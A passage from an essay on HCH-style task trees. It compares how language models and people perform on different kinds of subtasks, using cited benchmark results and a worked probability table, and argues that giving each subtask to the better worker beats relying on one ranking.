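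Similar contrasts occur within a single model. In December 2025, The Decoder's *New benchmark shows LLMs still can't do real scientific research* reported that GPT-5 scored 0.85 on planning how to make a molecule and 0.23 on working out a molecule's structure from measurements, so an average of the two scores would not describe its performance on either task.

Language models may, unexpectedly, have more trouble with the job of a lower node than with the job of the top node. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had six models write research proposals using only literature from up to 2025, then compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the human communities on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. Choosing a direction sounds like the top node's job, and filling in the approach sounds like a job for the nodes below.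 However, a proposal that nobody pursued in 2026 may still have been good.

A worker's score also depends on what it can remember in the tree. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* covers a test in which players must work out how unfamiliar environments behave. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. It scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the system also preserved its earlier reasoning. A node in a tree usually passes on only notes, so the lower score may better predict how this model would do there.

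A single ranking of people and models can therefore give bad advice about whom to put in a tree. Take two invented workers. The model gets 99.9% of routine steps right and 60% of research judgments. The person gets 97% of routine steps right and 77% of judgments. If every answer has to be right, their chances are as follows:

| Task | Model only | Person only | Model for routine steps, person for judgments |
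|---|---|---|---|
| 100 routine steps, 3 judgments | 20% | 2% | 41% |
| 1 routine step, 3 judgments | 22% | 44% | 46% |

The model is the better choice for the first task and the person for the second. Giving each kind of subtask to the worker who does it better works better than using either worker for everything. Ideal HCH doesn't have that option, because every node is a copy of Hugh. Hugh would have to be above the threshold for every kind of subtask the question needs, or have an outside source to consult for the ones he can't do.
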